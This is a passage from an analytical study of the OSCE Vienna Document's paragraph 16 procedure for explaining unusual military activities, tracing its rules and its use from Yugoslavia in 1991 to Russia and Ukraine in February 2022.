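| Who chairs it | No rule | No rule | Chairperson-in-Office or a representative |
| Who reports on it | The two states, jointly or separately | The two states, jointly or separately | Chairperson-in-Office or a representative |
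| Who calls the meeting of all states | Requesting State | Requesting State | Either state, or both |
| Who convenes it | No rule | No rule | Chairperson-in-Office or a representative |
| Its forum | Conflict Prevention Centre | Permanent Committee | Permanent Council and Forum for Security Co-operation, jointly |
| Attendance | States involved "undertake to be represented" | States involved "undertake to be represented" | No such undertaking, but the two states "will present their points of view" |
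| Outcome | No rule | The Committee uses "all its competences" to contribute to a solution | Joint assessment, after which measures may be recommended |

The early rules on the consultation meeting favoured the state under suspicion. Only that state could invite others, so a small country worried about a large neighbour might have faced that neighbour and its allies alone. The two governments could then issue incompatible reports, and absent states would have had to guess which was more accurate. From 1999 the requesting state could also bring supporters, and a chair, in most years from outside the dispute, wrote the report.

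Changes to the rules moved the meeting of all states closer to the political centre of the organisation. In 1990 the Conflict Prevention Centre, a new body with a narrow remit, was responsible for the meeting. The Permanent Committee, which dealt with all of the organisation's business, took over in 1994 and soon became the Permanent Council. In 1999 the Forum joined the Council in this role.

The responding State also gained from the rewriting, because it could now call the meeting of all states itself and the new text dropped the undertaking to be represented there.

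### Whether a state still has to attend

In the 1990 CSCE text, the states "involved in the matter to be discussed" committed to sending representatives to the meeting of all states. A government that stayed away from a meeting about its own forces would clearly have broken that commitment.

That sentence is missing from the 1999 text and from the current one. A government that wants to stay away can make a fair case that attendance is now optional, because the negotiators removed the sentence from the version they were revising. When negotiators delete a duty, the usual inference is that they no longer wanted it.

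However, the sentence that replaced it describes a meeting "during which the requesting and responding States will present their points of view". The states use "will" for their commitments throughout the document, including the commitment to reply within 48 hours. A government cannot present its point of view during a meeting it does not attend. It might argue that its written reply already contains its view, but that reading would make the words "during which" redundant. The same paragraph also commits both governments to seek a solution in good faith, which is hard to do without attending.

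On the better reading, a responding State that boycotts the joint meeting still breaks a commitment. The breach is less clear than it would have been in 1990, when States undertook to be represented, because an absent government can now dispute what the wording requires.

The case for a duty to attend is weaker for the consultation meeting. The undertaking of 1990 never covered it, and paragraph 16.2 has no sentence about presenting views. The duty would have to rest on the opening promise of paragraph 16, that the states "will... consult and co-operate with each other" about unusual activities, and on the description of the meeting as one "with the responding State". Refusing to come is refusing to consult, which seems enough to breach the general promise. A government that had already given a full reply could answer that it had consulted in writing, but one that had sent nothing could not.

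The change in who must attend was a clearer loss. The old undertaking applied to every state "involved in the matter", which would naturally include a country whose territory another country's brigades were using. The current sentence applies only to the requesting and responding States. If the requesting State writes only to the government commanding the brigades, the host government has no specific duty to attend, so a careful requesting State has another reason to write to both.

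It is uncertain why the negotiators dropped the undertaking. They may have thought it unnecessary once the meeting took place in bodies where every state keeps a permanent delegation, but that does not fully explain the change, because the states had already moved the meeting to such a body in 1994 and kept the undertaking. They may instead have felt that the new sentence made it redundant.

### What the joint meeting can do without agreement

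The neighbour can bring the other government's conduct before 56 other states solely because it is concerned. But it cannot get a ruling if that government objects, because the Permanent Council and the Forum decide by consensus.

The need for consensus affects "assess" and "recommend" differently. The Council and the Forum "will jointly assess the situation", so they must assess it, but the assessment need not be in writing. Delegates can hear both governments, compare the reply with what their own capitals have seen, and state their conclusions in turn. This counts as assessment, and no State can stop it by objecting. But the responding State can block any text the two bodies want to adopt in their own name, such as a finding that the deployment is unusual and the reply inadequate.

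Under the last clause of the paragraph, measures for stabilising the situation and halting the activities that cause concern "may then be recommended to the States involved", so a recommendation is optional. The clause does not specify who makes it. The speaker in the OSCE talk takes it to be the Council and the Forum, which is surely right and means that every recommendation needs consensus.

The measures could include setting a date for the brigades' return, moving them farther from the border, or having foreign officers visit the training area. "States involved" is plural, so the recommendations may also go to the neighbour, which might have called up reservists by then. Recommendations are only advice, even when every state has agreed to them. The joint meeting can't order the brigades home or send inspectors against the host's will, and paragraph 16.3 provides no follow-up to check whether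 states have taken the advice.

Under the more open wording of the Vienna Document of 1994, the Permanent Committee was to "use all its competences to contribute to a solution". This sounds stronger than a power to recommend, but the difference is probably small in practice. The Committee also worked by consensus, so it could use its competences only if the state accused of the unusual activity allowed it. The Permanent Council can still use its ordinary powers outside paragraph 16 on the same condition. The 1999 wording at least makes clear that the meeting may consider whether the activity should stop.

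The states have overruled a member before. In July 1992 they suspended Yugoslavia, and in December they decided to keep the suspension in force, as a footnote in the 1994 OSCE text records. They relied on an exception adopted in Prague in January 1992, which lets them act without the consent of the state concerned when it has clearly and grossly violated its commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Paragraph 16 contains no such exception for military activities. Even if it did, one ally of the state concerned could still block a decision by objecting.

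The OSCE's rules of procedure define consensus as the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State. On a literal reading, the states at a meeting could therefore adopt an assessment without the agreement of a government that stayed away. Similarly, in June 1950 the United Nations Security Council recommended that members help South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council. An OSCE chair would probably be reluctant to try this, because the absent government could send its objection in writing or ask a friendly delegation to raise it, and would remember the attempt the next time the chair needed its agreement.

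So a recommendation can pass only if the state complained of accepts it. The joint meeting therefore cannot stop a government determined to carry on, but it may help one that is looking for a way out. A government that moved its brigades in alarm may find it humiliating to withdraw them at a smaller neighbour's demand. It can more easily withdraw them on the advice of all 57 participating states, including itself.

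The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025) lists dependence on political will among the problems that limit the OSCE's tools, and finds that a lack of enforcement hampers its early-warning mechanism. Both criticisms fit paragraph 16, but governments may never have accepted a stronger version. Those that guard their freedom to move troops on their own territory probably agreed to let any neighbour summon them to a meeting only because the meeting could not bind them.

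### Six days from request to joint meeting

The reply, the consultation meeting and the joint meeting each have a limit of 48 hours. If the requesting State loses no time between them, the limits add up to 144 hours, or six days. The latest times for the two brigades, which left their bases at 10 p.m. on a Sunday, are as follows:

| Step | Latest time | Hours since the request | Hours since the brigades left |
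|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Tuesday, noon | 0 | 38 |
| Reply | Thursday, noon | 48 | 86 |
| Consultation meeting | Saturday, noon | 96 | 134 |
| Joint meeting | Monday, noon | 144 | 182 |

The calculation assumes that the neighbour asks for the consultation meeting as soon as it has read the reply, and for the joint meeting as soon as the consultation meeting starts. Real governments need longer. If officials spend a day checking the reply against satellite images and another day considering what they heard on Saturday, the joint meeting may not take place until Wednesday. No rule limits how long the requesting State may wait before calling either meeting.

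A responding State can also gain time by giving an incomplete reply. In the example, the neighbour still lacks a return date on Thursday. If it sends another request for the date, the other government gets another 48 hours, and the sequence moves back to Wednesday. The neighbour loses less time if it calls the consultation meeting at once and asks for the date there. If it receives no reply, it loses no more time, provided it treats the step as finished when the 48 hours end.

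The procedure can take less than six days, since every time limit is a maximum. The delegations are already in Vienna, so an ambassador can reach a meeting within an hour, though instructions from the capital may take longer. A government with nothing to hide might reply the same day.

The neighbour can save two more days if it doesn't have to hold the consultation meeting before it calls the joint one. Paragraph 16.3 doesn't require that order, although the speaker in the OSCE talk describes the joint meeting as the "third and final phase", available if the consultation meeting has not settled the matter. The 1990 text didn't require it either, and listed both meetings as options for the requesting State once it had considered the reply. If the neighbour goes straight to the joint meeting on Thursday, or calls both meetings at once, the total falls to 96 hours. But the neighbour then gives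 up the chance to settle the matter in a smaller group, where the other government may be franker.

A bolder reading would cut the time to 48 hours. The phrase "after considering the reply provided" appears in paragraph 16.2 but not in 16.3, so a government in a hurry might ask for an explanation and a joint meeting on the same day. This reading fits poorly with the procedure, which plainly puts the request for an explanation first, and other delegations could fairly complain that they had come to discuss a reply that was not yet due. No body gives binding rulings on such points. The OSCE cautions, in a booklet on its mechanisms, that its summary "may provide only one possible interpretation" of some provisions.

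Whichever route the neighbour takes, the time limits apply only to how soon the delegates must meet. Paragraph 16.3 sets no deadline for the assessment or for any recommendation. If the delegates can't agree, they may meet again the next day or the following week, and the brigades can stay where they are in the meantime.

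## How the procedure was used from 1991 to 2021

Austria and Italy made the first request on 27 June 1991, seven months after the states adopted the procedure. They asked Yugoslavia to explain its military deployment in Slovenia and near the Italian frontier. Slovenia had declared independence from Yugoslavia two days earlier, and the federal army was moving to regain control of the republic's borders. An OSCE booklet on its mechanisms (2011) lists this as the first of seven documented uses up to 2008. The best-known later uses, in 2014 and 2021, concerned Russian forces near Ukraine.

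### Yugoslavia and its neighbours, 1991–92

According to Schmidt's *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management*, Yugoslavia replied but treated the fighting as a domestic conflict and did little to calm its neighbours. Paragraph 16 does not exempt operations at home, and an army fighting a few kilometres from a border can alarm the neighbouring country as much as one on manoeuvres.

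Austria then requested a meeting of all the states without first meeting Yugoslavia alone. The Consultative Committee met the day after the request, and the meeting ended with a statement by the committee's chairman. Dunay treats it as established practice that the requesting State may choose either meeting. This is the best evidence on the question, which the document's wording leaves open.

On 28 June Luxembourg also used the new Berlin procedure for political emergencies, and more than enough states supported the request to get a meeting. Delegates meeting in Prague on 3 and 4 July offered Yugoslavia a good-offices mission and also wanted to send observers. The Yugoslav delegates agreed to observers in principle but needed confirmation from Belgrade. The Los Angeles Times' *Europeans Move to Send Observers to Yugoslavia* reported that the plan stalled without it because the CSCE could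 act only unanimously. The fighting in Slovenia ended within days, after the European Community brokered a settlement, so it is hard to credit either procedure with ending it.

Hungary was more cautious. On 26 August it asked Yugoslavia about flights through Hungarian airspace and troop movements at the border. After Yugoslavia replied, Hungary asked for a meeting between the two governments only, which opened the next day at the Conflict Prevention Centre. Some Hungarians had wanted a meeting of all the states, to attract public attention. Dunay explains that Hungary preferred to keep the larger meeting in reserve in case the flights continued. A European Community ceasefire deadline had also not yet expired, and calling everyone to Vienna would have implied that Hungary expected the Yugoslav army to ignore it.

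The two governments agreed on a joint report, which Hungary presented on the day the meeting ended. This is the clearest case of co-operation from the 1990s, since Yugoslavia also replied and attended the meeting. But the co-operation didn't solve the problem, and in October a Yugoslav aircraft dropped bombs on the Hungarian border town of Barcs.

On 8 April 1992 Yugoslavia itself used the procedure, asking Hungary about an alleged attack on Yugoslav army units from Hungarian territory. Hungary replied, and Yugoslavia did not ask for a meeting.

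### Kosovo, 1999

Nobody used the procedure again for seven years. After NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999, Belarus asked seven governments to explain the operation. Dunay dates the request to 1 April, while the OSCE dates it to 6 April. Five of the governments were NATO members (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy). The others were Bosnia and Herzegovina and what is now North Macedonia. Belarus asked about the legal basis of the operation, the size of the forces and how long it would last.

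The Belarusian ambassador later told the other delegations that the United Kingdom, Italy and Macedonia had replied after the 48-hour deadline and that Bosnia and Herzegovina had not replied at all. The other three of the seven states had replied on time. Two of the three governments that replied late would later insist on the deadline when Russia was the state asked to explain.

Belarus called neither meeting. It made a statement under "any other business" at an ordinary joint session of the Permanent Council and the Forum, and the United States and France answered. When Russia used the Berlin procedure, it sent a request to all 19 NATO members on 21 April and received replies two days later, but it did not seek a meeting either. Dunay suggests that Russia had achieved its aim by making its objection public, and that the same may be true of Belarus. Russia would also have struggled to find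 the twelve supporters it needed to call a meeting under the Berlin procedure, while Belarus could have called one without any supporters.

The United States argued at the time that complying with such requests would endanger NATO's operational security, according to Anthony's *The application of European confidence-building measures and confidence- and security-building measures*. This is a reasonable worry for a government at war, but any government planning a war could make the same argument, and the Vienna Document doesn't recognise it as a reason to withhold an answer. NATO countries were more open to inspections. Schmidt writes that they let Russia and Belarus inspect their preparations as a kind of confidence-building measure, although American forces had feared that this might limit their freedom of action.

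The OSCE's list omits Russia's question to Albania in May 1999 about activity on Albanian territory, so it may omit other requests too. Dunay concluded soon afterwards that the procedure had only a slim chance of playing any further role, a forecast that held for about seven years. The Permanent Council now met all year round, so a worried government could raise a troop movement there without invoking any procedure, and some governments preferred to settle disagreements privately.

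### Georgia and Russia, 2008

On 20 April 2008 an aircraft shot down a Georgian drone over Abkhazia, a region of Georgia that broke away in the early 1990s and where Russian troops served as peacekeepers. The OSCE's chair proposed that the Permanent Council ask the Forum for military advice on the incident, but on 24 April the states failed to agree even to that. United Nations observers concluded on 26 May that the aircraft was Russian, and two days later Georgia sent Russia a request under paragraph 16.

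Russia replied, and the two governments held a consultation meeting at Georgia's request. On 30 May Russia sent Georgia two requests of its own. One concerned Georgian drone flights over Abkhazia, and the other alleged that Georgia had repeatedly violated a 1994 ceasefire agreement. Georgia replied to both, and the governments held consultation meetings on them too.

After the chair reported on the consultation meetings, Russia was the first to call for a joint meeting, even on the request that Georgia had addressed to it. Georgia called for one a day later. The intervals on the OSCE's list suggest that one joint meeting dealt with all three requests.

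Both governments answered every request and attended every meeting, the best procedural record of any case. About ten weeks later, in August, they fought a five-day war.

The requests dealt with drones and ceasefire violations in Abkhazia, while the war began around South Ossetia, another breakaway region. No request on the OSCE's list concerns the forces that gathered before the war, so the procedure could hardly have produced an explanation of them. Schmidt writes that an observation flight over Georgia in April and an arms control inspection there in June pointed to unusual military preparations, but that nobody took these warnings seriously. In July the OSCE's mission arranged a prisoner exchange, which briefly lowered tension.

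One more request probably would not have prevented the war. In *Military confidence-building in crises* (2020), a study of Georgia and Ukraine, Johan Engvall found that parties deliberately seeking war tend "to dilute compliance, to diminish transparency and to conceal intent through disinformation" (quoted in Davis). This is a serious reason not to expect much from asking for an explanation, because the government whose answer matters most has the strongest reason to give a false one.

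Engvall's account fits Ukraine better than the exchanges of May and June 2008, when both governments took part in the procedure and used it to put accusations on record. Their attendance did not show that either meant to keep the peace, since each could attend the meetings while preparing for war.

### Ukraine, 2014

On 26 February 2014 Russia gave notice of an exercise with 38,000 troops. The German diplomat Lüdeking explains that the troops had received no warning, so the requirement to give 42 days' notice did not apply, and that none of the individual exercise scenarios was large enough to require observers. Russia thus used both the exception for snap exercises and the separate counting of smaller ones. Switzerland, Lithuania and Ukraine carried out inspections in March, while soldiers without insignia were taking over Crimea. Schmidt writes that inspections showed the large Russian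 manoeuvres outside the conflict area were not directed against other countries.

Ukraine first used a neighbouring provision, paragraph 18, which encourages a state to invite others to see for themselves when a military activity causes concern. No state had used it by 2011. After a joint meeting on 4 March, 18 states agreed to send 35 unarmed military personnel, who were to start in Odessa, according to the OSCE (2014). They then tried to reach Crimea, which Ukraine no longer controlled, but armed men repeatedly turned them back. A second group visited the south and east of Ukraine later that month. In all, 30 states took part.

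Anthony reports that Canada, Estonia, Ukraine and the United States each asked Russia between March and May to explain its military activities near the Ukrainian border. Russia replied to at least the first requests but did not supply all the information requested. The requesting States then called meetings, and joint meetings took place on 7, 17 and 30 April, none of which Russia attended.

The United States and Ukraine called the first of these meetings. According to TASS, Russia's Foreign Ministry called such meetings "groundless" and contrary to the chapter of the Vienna Document that contains the procedure, and described the troop activity as day-to-day activity on national territory. Russia could have made that argument at the meeting.

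The American delegation maintained that the forces were large enough to require notice. It added that governments unconvinced of this could still ask Russia about unusual activity, according to the statement reproduced in Scoop's *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*. This argument was sensible because it did not depend on counting troops that the delegates had not been allowed to see.

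The 55th joint meeting, on 17 April, followed a request by Canada and Estonia, neither of which borders Ukraine. Russia had called the request "immoral" and "groundless". Ambassador Daniel Baer replied in the US Mission to the OSCE's *Statement on Russia's Unusual Military Activity Along the Ukrainian Border* (2014) that proximity did not determine whose security concerns were valid, a position that paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document supports.

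Baer also argued that Russia had to attend, since the Vienna Document has no provision for refusing. This argument is weaker, because the lack of such a provision does not by itself oblige a state to attend. He would have done better to cite the sentence in which both governments "will present their points of view". Baer urged Russia to accept extra inspections and send its troops back to their peacetime locations. While the delegates were meeting, President Vladimir Putin admitted on a phone-in programme that Russian forces had been in Crimea before the referendum there. Russia had previously let the world believe these troops were local volunteers.

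Ukraine called the 56th joint meeting for the afternoon of 30 April, after the earlier steps had failed. Russia did not attend. Its ambassador, Andrei Kelin, said he had already addressed the matter in the Permanent Council that morning and saw no point in explaining it twice in a day (TASS's *Russia refrains from attending OSCE Permanent Council meeting on Ukraine*). This was a better excuse than calling the meeting groundless, because much the same delegations would have heard him. But the morning session was not the joint assessment that Ukraine had a right to call, and Kelin could have repeated his explanation quickly. That day, separatists in eastern Ukraine were still holding a German-led inspection team and its Ukrainian escorts, whom they had seized on 25 April and would release on 3 May.

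Russia defended its conduct more fully in November. Anthony quotes its delegation as saying that it had answered the first requests from Ukraine, the United States and Canada "in sufficient detail", and that the detail had matched the "specificity, argumentation and credibility" of the requests. On this view, a responding State can judge the quality of a request and adjust the detail of its answer accordingly, but paragraph 16.1.3 does not provide for this.

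The events of 1999 gave Russia a better argument. Anthony considers that Russia treated the requests of 2014 broadly as Western governments had treated those over Kosovo, and he seems right that the replies were similarly thin. The comparison does not extend to the meetings. Belarus never called one in 1999, so nobody can say whether Western governments would have attended. The comparison also excuses neither side. Baer told the April meeting that the Vienna Document was never meant as a "fair-weather instrument", a principle that would have been equally sound in 1999.

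Russia also complained that Western states were using inspections to show support for Ukraine. It still received 37 visits of various kinds that year under military transparency agreements, and in March it accepted an extra observation flight by Ukraine. It resisted most when other governments asked it to explain a particular deployment in front of all participating states.

### Ukraine, April 2021

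In the spring of 2021 Russia again moved large forces towards Ukraine and into Crimea, and on 7 April Ukraine requested an explanation. Russia refused, stating that "it does not conduct such activities", according to the Ukrainian Foreign Ministry in Suspilne's *Russia refused to explain the increase in its troops*. Russia denied the movement although it was visible in satellite images.

Sweden, which held the OSCE chair, convened the consultation meeting on 10 April, but Russia did not attend. Radio Liberty obtained the chair's report on the meeting. France and Germany urged Russia to "reconsider its approach", and Poland said Russia's absence did not help to dispel concerns about the troops (*Western Countries Knock Russia for Not Attending Talks on Ukraine*).

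Ukraine then asked for the joint meeting, and Sweden and Armenia, which chaired the Forum, held it on 14 April. This was seven days after the request, one day more than the procedure's time limits allow in total. Some encyclopedia entries place the meeting in April 2022, after the invasion had begun. The OSCE's *Journal of the 81st Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* lists statements by Ukraine, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, the European Union, Turkey and several others.

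Russia probably attended the joint meeting on 14 April but declined to explain anything there, although accounts often say that it missed this meeting as well as the consultation meeting. Davis cites a news report for Russia's absence, but the report is dated 10 April and can only concern the consultation meeting. At the session on 14 April the American delegate used a "right of reply to Russia", which suggests that a Russian delegate had spoken. According to a later American statement, Moscow claimed that its actions "required no further explanation". If Russia did attend without explaining its actions, it complied better than in 2014 with the duty to attend, but no better with the duty to give information.

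Individual delegations also made recommendations. The US Mission to the OSCE (2021) proposed that Russia give a briefing that followed the questions in Ukraine's request and invite other states to visit under paragraph 18, as Ukraine had done in 2014. It also reminded the other delegations that Russia had refused to explain itself in 2014 and that Ukraine's fears had soon proved well founded.

On 22 April Russia ordered a partial pullback. Its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the movements were a snap readiness check that had achieved its aims, and that the troops should be back at their bases by 1 May. This purpose and end date were most of what a reasonable reply to Ukraine would have contained, but Russia announced them through the press, two weeks after telling Ukraine that no such activity was taking place.

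The meetings may not have caused the pullback, which came eight days after the second one. Russia was under other pressures, including a telephone call on 13 April in which President Joe Biden offered Putin a summit, and it may always have intended to leave in late April. *Russia's Ongoing Aggression Against Ukraine and Illegal Occupation of Crimea* (2021), by the US Mission to the OSCE, reported on 27 May that significant numbers of forces remained along the border and in Crimea. Russia admitted Swiss inspectors to two border regions that month, but in November it began to build up its forces again.

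### The record as a whole

| Date | Asked by | Asked | Subject | Reply | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Austria and Italy | Yugoslavia | Troops in Slovenia and near Italy | Called it a domestic matter | All states |
| August 1991 | Hungary | Yugoslavia | Overflights and troops at the border | Yes | The two governments, with a joint report |
| April 1992 | Yugoslavia | Hungary | Alleged attack from Hungary | Yes | None |
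| April 1999 | Belarus | Seven states | NATO's operation over Kosovo | Three on time, three late, one missing | None under the procedure |
| May 2008 | Georgia | Russia | Drone incident over Abkhazia | Yes | Consultation and joint |
| May 2008 | Russia | Georgia | Drone flights over Abkhazia | Yes | Consultation and joint |
| May 2008 | Russia | Georgia | Alleged ceasefire violations | Yes | Consultation and joint |
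| March–May 2014 | Ukraine, United States, Canada, Estonia | Russia | Forces near Ukraine | Partial | Three joint meetings, Russia absent |
| April 2021 | Ukraine | Russia | Forces near Ukraine and in Crimea | Bare denial | Consultation without Russia, then joint |

The seven requests on the OSCE's list went to thirteen addressees, counting a government once for each request it received, and twelve replied. Russia also replied in 2014 and 2021, though poorly. Schmidt, who counts the same seven uses, judges that most left the requesting party dissatisfied, and the later cases were no better. The 48-hour deadline is evidently much more effective at getting a reply than at getting an explanation.

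How much a government explained seems to have depended on what it was asked about. Yugoslavia could discuss stray aircraft with Hungary, and Russia and Georgia could argue about drones, because an honest answer would have done them little harm or because each side had a grievance it wanted others to hear. When the question was about an operation a government had already decided on, as in Slovenia, Kosovo and Crimea, the replies gave little information, whichever government was answering. The wording of paragraph 16 can't explain the difference, because Russia attended the meetings of 2008 and boycotted those of 2014 under the same rules.

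Nine entries are too few for statistical analysis, a caution Dunay already made about the 1990s, and they are a skewed sample. A government that worries about a neighbour's exercise can telephone, and if the answer satisfies it, no request reaches the OSCE. The table therefore contains mostly disputes that easier methods had failed to settle, and it probably makes requesting an explanation look less useful than it is. The procedure may also have discouraged some deployments that governments would have found awkward to explain, and these would not appear in any list.

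Even with that allowance, the procedure did not clearly stop a military operation in any case, and only April 2021 comes close. Russia behaved then much as it had in 2014, but the immediate outcomes were quite different. A government watching the border in the spring of 2021 could not have told from Russia's denial and its absence from the meeting alone whether the troops were about to attack or go home.

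## February 2022: Ukraine's request and Russia's absence

By the start of 2022 Russia had rebuilt its forces near Ukraine, and foreign inspectors could no longer inspect them. Davis reports that Latvia asked in January to inspect parts of Russia's Bryansk and Smolensk regions and that Russia declined, reportedly because of Covid-19. Belarus also cited Covid-19 when it refused a Latvian inspection, although it was about to hold a large joint exercise with Russia called Union Resolve. President Emmanuel Macron of France met Putin in Moscow on 7 February and said afterwards that Putin had assured him Russia would not make the crisis worse.

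Lithuania, also on behalf of Latvia and Estonia, sent Belarus a request under paragraph 16 on 9 February, and Ukraine sent one to Russia on 11 February.

### The request of 11 February

Ukraine asked about Russian forces in the areas next to its territory and in "temporarily occupied" Crimea. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, published the questions, which appear in Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. Ukraine wanted to know the activities' objectives, precise location and end dates. It also asked for the designation, subordination, number and types of the formations, and for the types of equipment.

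Kyiv also said it would call a meeting if Moscow's reply was missing, insufficient or irrelevant, according to Promote Ukraine's *Kyiv requests Moscow to explain military activity near borders*.

The 48 hours ran out on Sunday 13 February. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request* reports that Kuleba announced late that day that Russia had not answered. Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up* quotes him asking for a meeting "with Russia and all participating states within 48 hours". This was the consultation meeting, although all participating states were invited. Ukraine called the joint meeting separately, three days later.

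### Whether Russia replied

Russia did reply to Ukraine's request, contrary to many accounts of the crisis. It sent two letters, but neither contained the information Ukraine had asked for.

Russia circulated its first letter a few hours after the deadline. Oleg Nikolenko, Ukraine's Foreign Ministry spokesman, acknowledged it at a briefing covered in Suspilne's *The Foreign Ministry explained why they do not consider Russia's letter*. He did not count it as a reply because it made accusations against Ukraine and gave none of the requested facts. Russia had also marked the letter as unrelated to the Vienna Document procedure, presumably so that nobody could later say it had accepted that the procedure applied.

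Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said Russia had replied by letter that it was conducting no "unusual" activities near Ukraine's borders, so there were no grounds for the procedure. In the same letter, Russia accused Ukraine of massing troops and shelling civilians in the Donbas, the part of eastern Ukraine where Kyiv had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. Russia repeated the denial in a second letter on 14 February. The fullest English text of Zakharova's account is Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry, Mikhail Zakharova*, a rough translation that gets her first name wrong.

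These accounts are compatible. Zakharova gave no date for the first letter, so the claim that it was late rests mainly on Nikolenko, though Lithuania also complained that Russia had not answered "in a timely and proper manner". Canada criticised the content of "Russia's response", and Germany, speaking also for France, said Russia "did not reply properly". Davis is therefore right that Russia missed the deadline. Russia then sent a bare denial, which left Ukraine no better informed.

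The letter Russia sent at three in the morning on Monday did not list its units or their return dates, so Ukraine could reject it both for missing the deadline and for its content. Had the letter included those details, Ukraine would have looked unreasonable in calling a meeting about a missing reply.

### The consultation meeting of 15 February

The consultation meeting took place on Tuesday 15 February, and Russia did not attend. Ukraine's statement later that week gives the date as 16 February, but this must be a mistake. The Permanent Council's journal for that week, published as the OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022), gives the 15th, as do the European Union, Bulgaria and Turkey. Kuleba also wrote on the 16th that Russia had refused to attend "yesterday's meeting". Whoever drafted the Ukrainian statement probably confused the consultation with the joint meeting about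 Belarus, which took place on the 16th.

Forty-four of the 57 participating States attended. Ukraine said this showed that an absolute majority took Russia's activities very seriously. That is a fair reading, although a government can attend without sharing the concern. A smaller meeting might have let the responding State speak more freely, but Russia might have stayed away from that too.

The OSCE Chairperson-in-Office, the Polish foreign minister Zbigniew Rau, was in Moscow that day, so a representative presumably chaired the meeting in Vienna. Russia received Rau but refused to attend the meeting, which his staff had convened.

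The delegations asked questions of Russia, which was absent, and the chair collected them in a report to all participating States. The United States asked six questions, which covered locations, units, dates of return and why Russia thought the procedure did not apply to such a large build-up. It also asked whether Russia intended an amphibious landing from the Black Sea and, if so, where and with how many troops. According to TASS, the meeting ended without agreement.

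### Russia's reasons for staying away

Zakharova explained the refusal on the day of the meeting. Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting* quotes her as saying that Russia was conducting no "extraordinary" activity covered by the procedure. She said Russia had used the second letter to deny any significant activity requiring notice under the Vienna Document, and to say that it would therefore attend neither the consultations nor a possible joint meeting.

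This argument confuses the duty to give notice, which depends on the thresholds, with the duty to answer a request, which does not. Even under the thresholds, the denial was hard to believe. Ukraine estimated that Russia had more than 1,800 tanks near the Ukrainian border and in Crimea, and a single activity involving at least 250 tanks requires notice. Russia could have claimed that these tanks belonged to many separate activities, each below the limit, but it would then have had to describe some of them.

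Konstantin Gavrilov, who led Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, gave TASS a slightly fuller version on 17 February, saying that an official note to Ukraine and Poland had described all the troop movements as part of "planned combat training" that required no notice. If so, Russia did state a purpose, though without units, numbers or dates. Russia presumably chose the word "planned" to answer "unscheduled" in paragraph 16, but its neighbours could not be reassured by a plan it had not shared with them.

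Zakharova also said Russia could have left the request unanswered because of its "unacceptable" wording on the status of Crimea. Ukraine could hardly have avoided the subject, since it was asking about forces in Crimea and regarded the peninsula as its own, though it might have found a more neutral phrase. Nothing in paragraph 16 lets a government disregard a request because it dislikes the wording, and Russia did not in the end rely on this objection.

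Russia's other complaint, which its officials kept repeating, was that Ukraine was the one behaving unusually. Four years later, *О специальной военной операции по демилитаризации и денацификации Украины* (Zhdanova, 2026), a statement by the head of the same delegation on the "special military operation", Russia's name for the war, described the exercises with Belarus as routine. Zhdanova said that the West had discredited the procedure by using it against Russia while Kyiv was preparing an offensive in the Donbas. The United States had told the joint meeting in 2022 that reports by the OSCE's own monitors in Ukraine contained no evidence of a Ukrainian escalation.

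If Russia feared a Ukrainian offensive, it could have sent Ukraine its own request, as it had with Georgia in 2008. None of the meetings listed in that week's OSCE journals concerned such a request. Lithuania complained that Russia had instead used its notifications on the OSCE Communications Network to accuse Ukraine of preparing to retake the Donbas by force.

Gavrilov used harsher language than Zakharova, saying Russia would not join in a "mass psychosis orchestrated by the Anglo-Saxons". According to the United Kingdom, the Russian delegation had told the Forum for Security Co-operation on 16 February that it would never take part in the procedure. However, Russia had taken part in 2008, both as the requesting State and as the responding State.

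In the argument over whether the procedure applied, Sweden's delegation said the Vienna Document "does not give a participating State interpretive precedence" when another state has raised a concern, so the responding state cannot decide alone that there is nothing to explain. Norway agreed, and the wording of paragraph 16 supports their reading.

Russia still attended other OSCE meetings. On 17 February, between the two meetings it missed, its delegation spoke at length about Ukraine at the regular session of the Permanent Council. It mocked the "myth" of an imminent invasion, listed the dates on which one had supposedly been due, and predicted that there would now be new ones. It also pointed out, correctly, that senior Ukrainians had doubted the warnings. Ukraine's defence minister had said on 25 January that Russia had not yet formed a force capable of a full-scale invasion. But this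 uncertainty was a good reason for Ukraine to ask about the troops. Russia could choose its subject at the regular session, whereas other delegations at a paragraph 16 meeting would have expected it to answer a list of questions.

Russia also made sure the joint meeting could not decide anything without it. Zakharova said Russia had warned its partners that it opposed any decision at these meetings, and Gavrilov repeated the objection on 17 February. The other states therefore could not treat Russia's boycott as consent.

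### The joint meeting of 18 February

Kuleba called for the joint meeting on Wednesday 16 February. By then Russia was announcing that some units had finished their exercises and were returning to base. He replied that statements about withdrawal were not enough and that Ukraine needed "transparency and facts".

Events were moving faster than the procedure. On Thursday 17 February shells hit a kindergarten in Stanytsia Luhanska, a Ukrainian-held town near the front line in the Donbas, while 20 children and 18 staff were there. Ukraine told the OSCE that Russian-led forces had carried out more than 40 attacks along the line that day, and suspected that they were creating a pretext for an invasion. The United States said it had known for several weeks that Russia planned to fake a Ukrainian attack.

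The meeting ran from 10 a.m. to 12.10 p.m. on Friday 18 February, according to the OSCE's journal, *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022). Twenty-three delegations spoke. Russia was absent, and none of its military allies spoke.

Ukraine presented the most detailed estimate. It counted 87 to 100 Russian battalion tactical groups near its border and in Crimea, with a total of 126,500 to 150,000 troops. These groups were the reinforced battalions in which the Russian army then fought. The troops had 54 Iskander missile systems, more than 4,800 armoured combat vehicles, more than 1,700 artillery systems and over 600 multiple rocket launchers, as well as tanks. Ukraine also counted about 430 combat aircraft and 360 helicopters ready for use, and a naval force in the region of about 70 ships and boats, including 11 landing ships.

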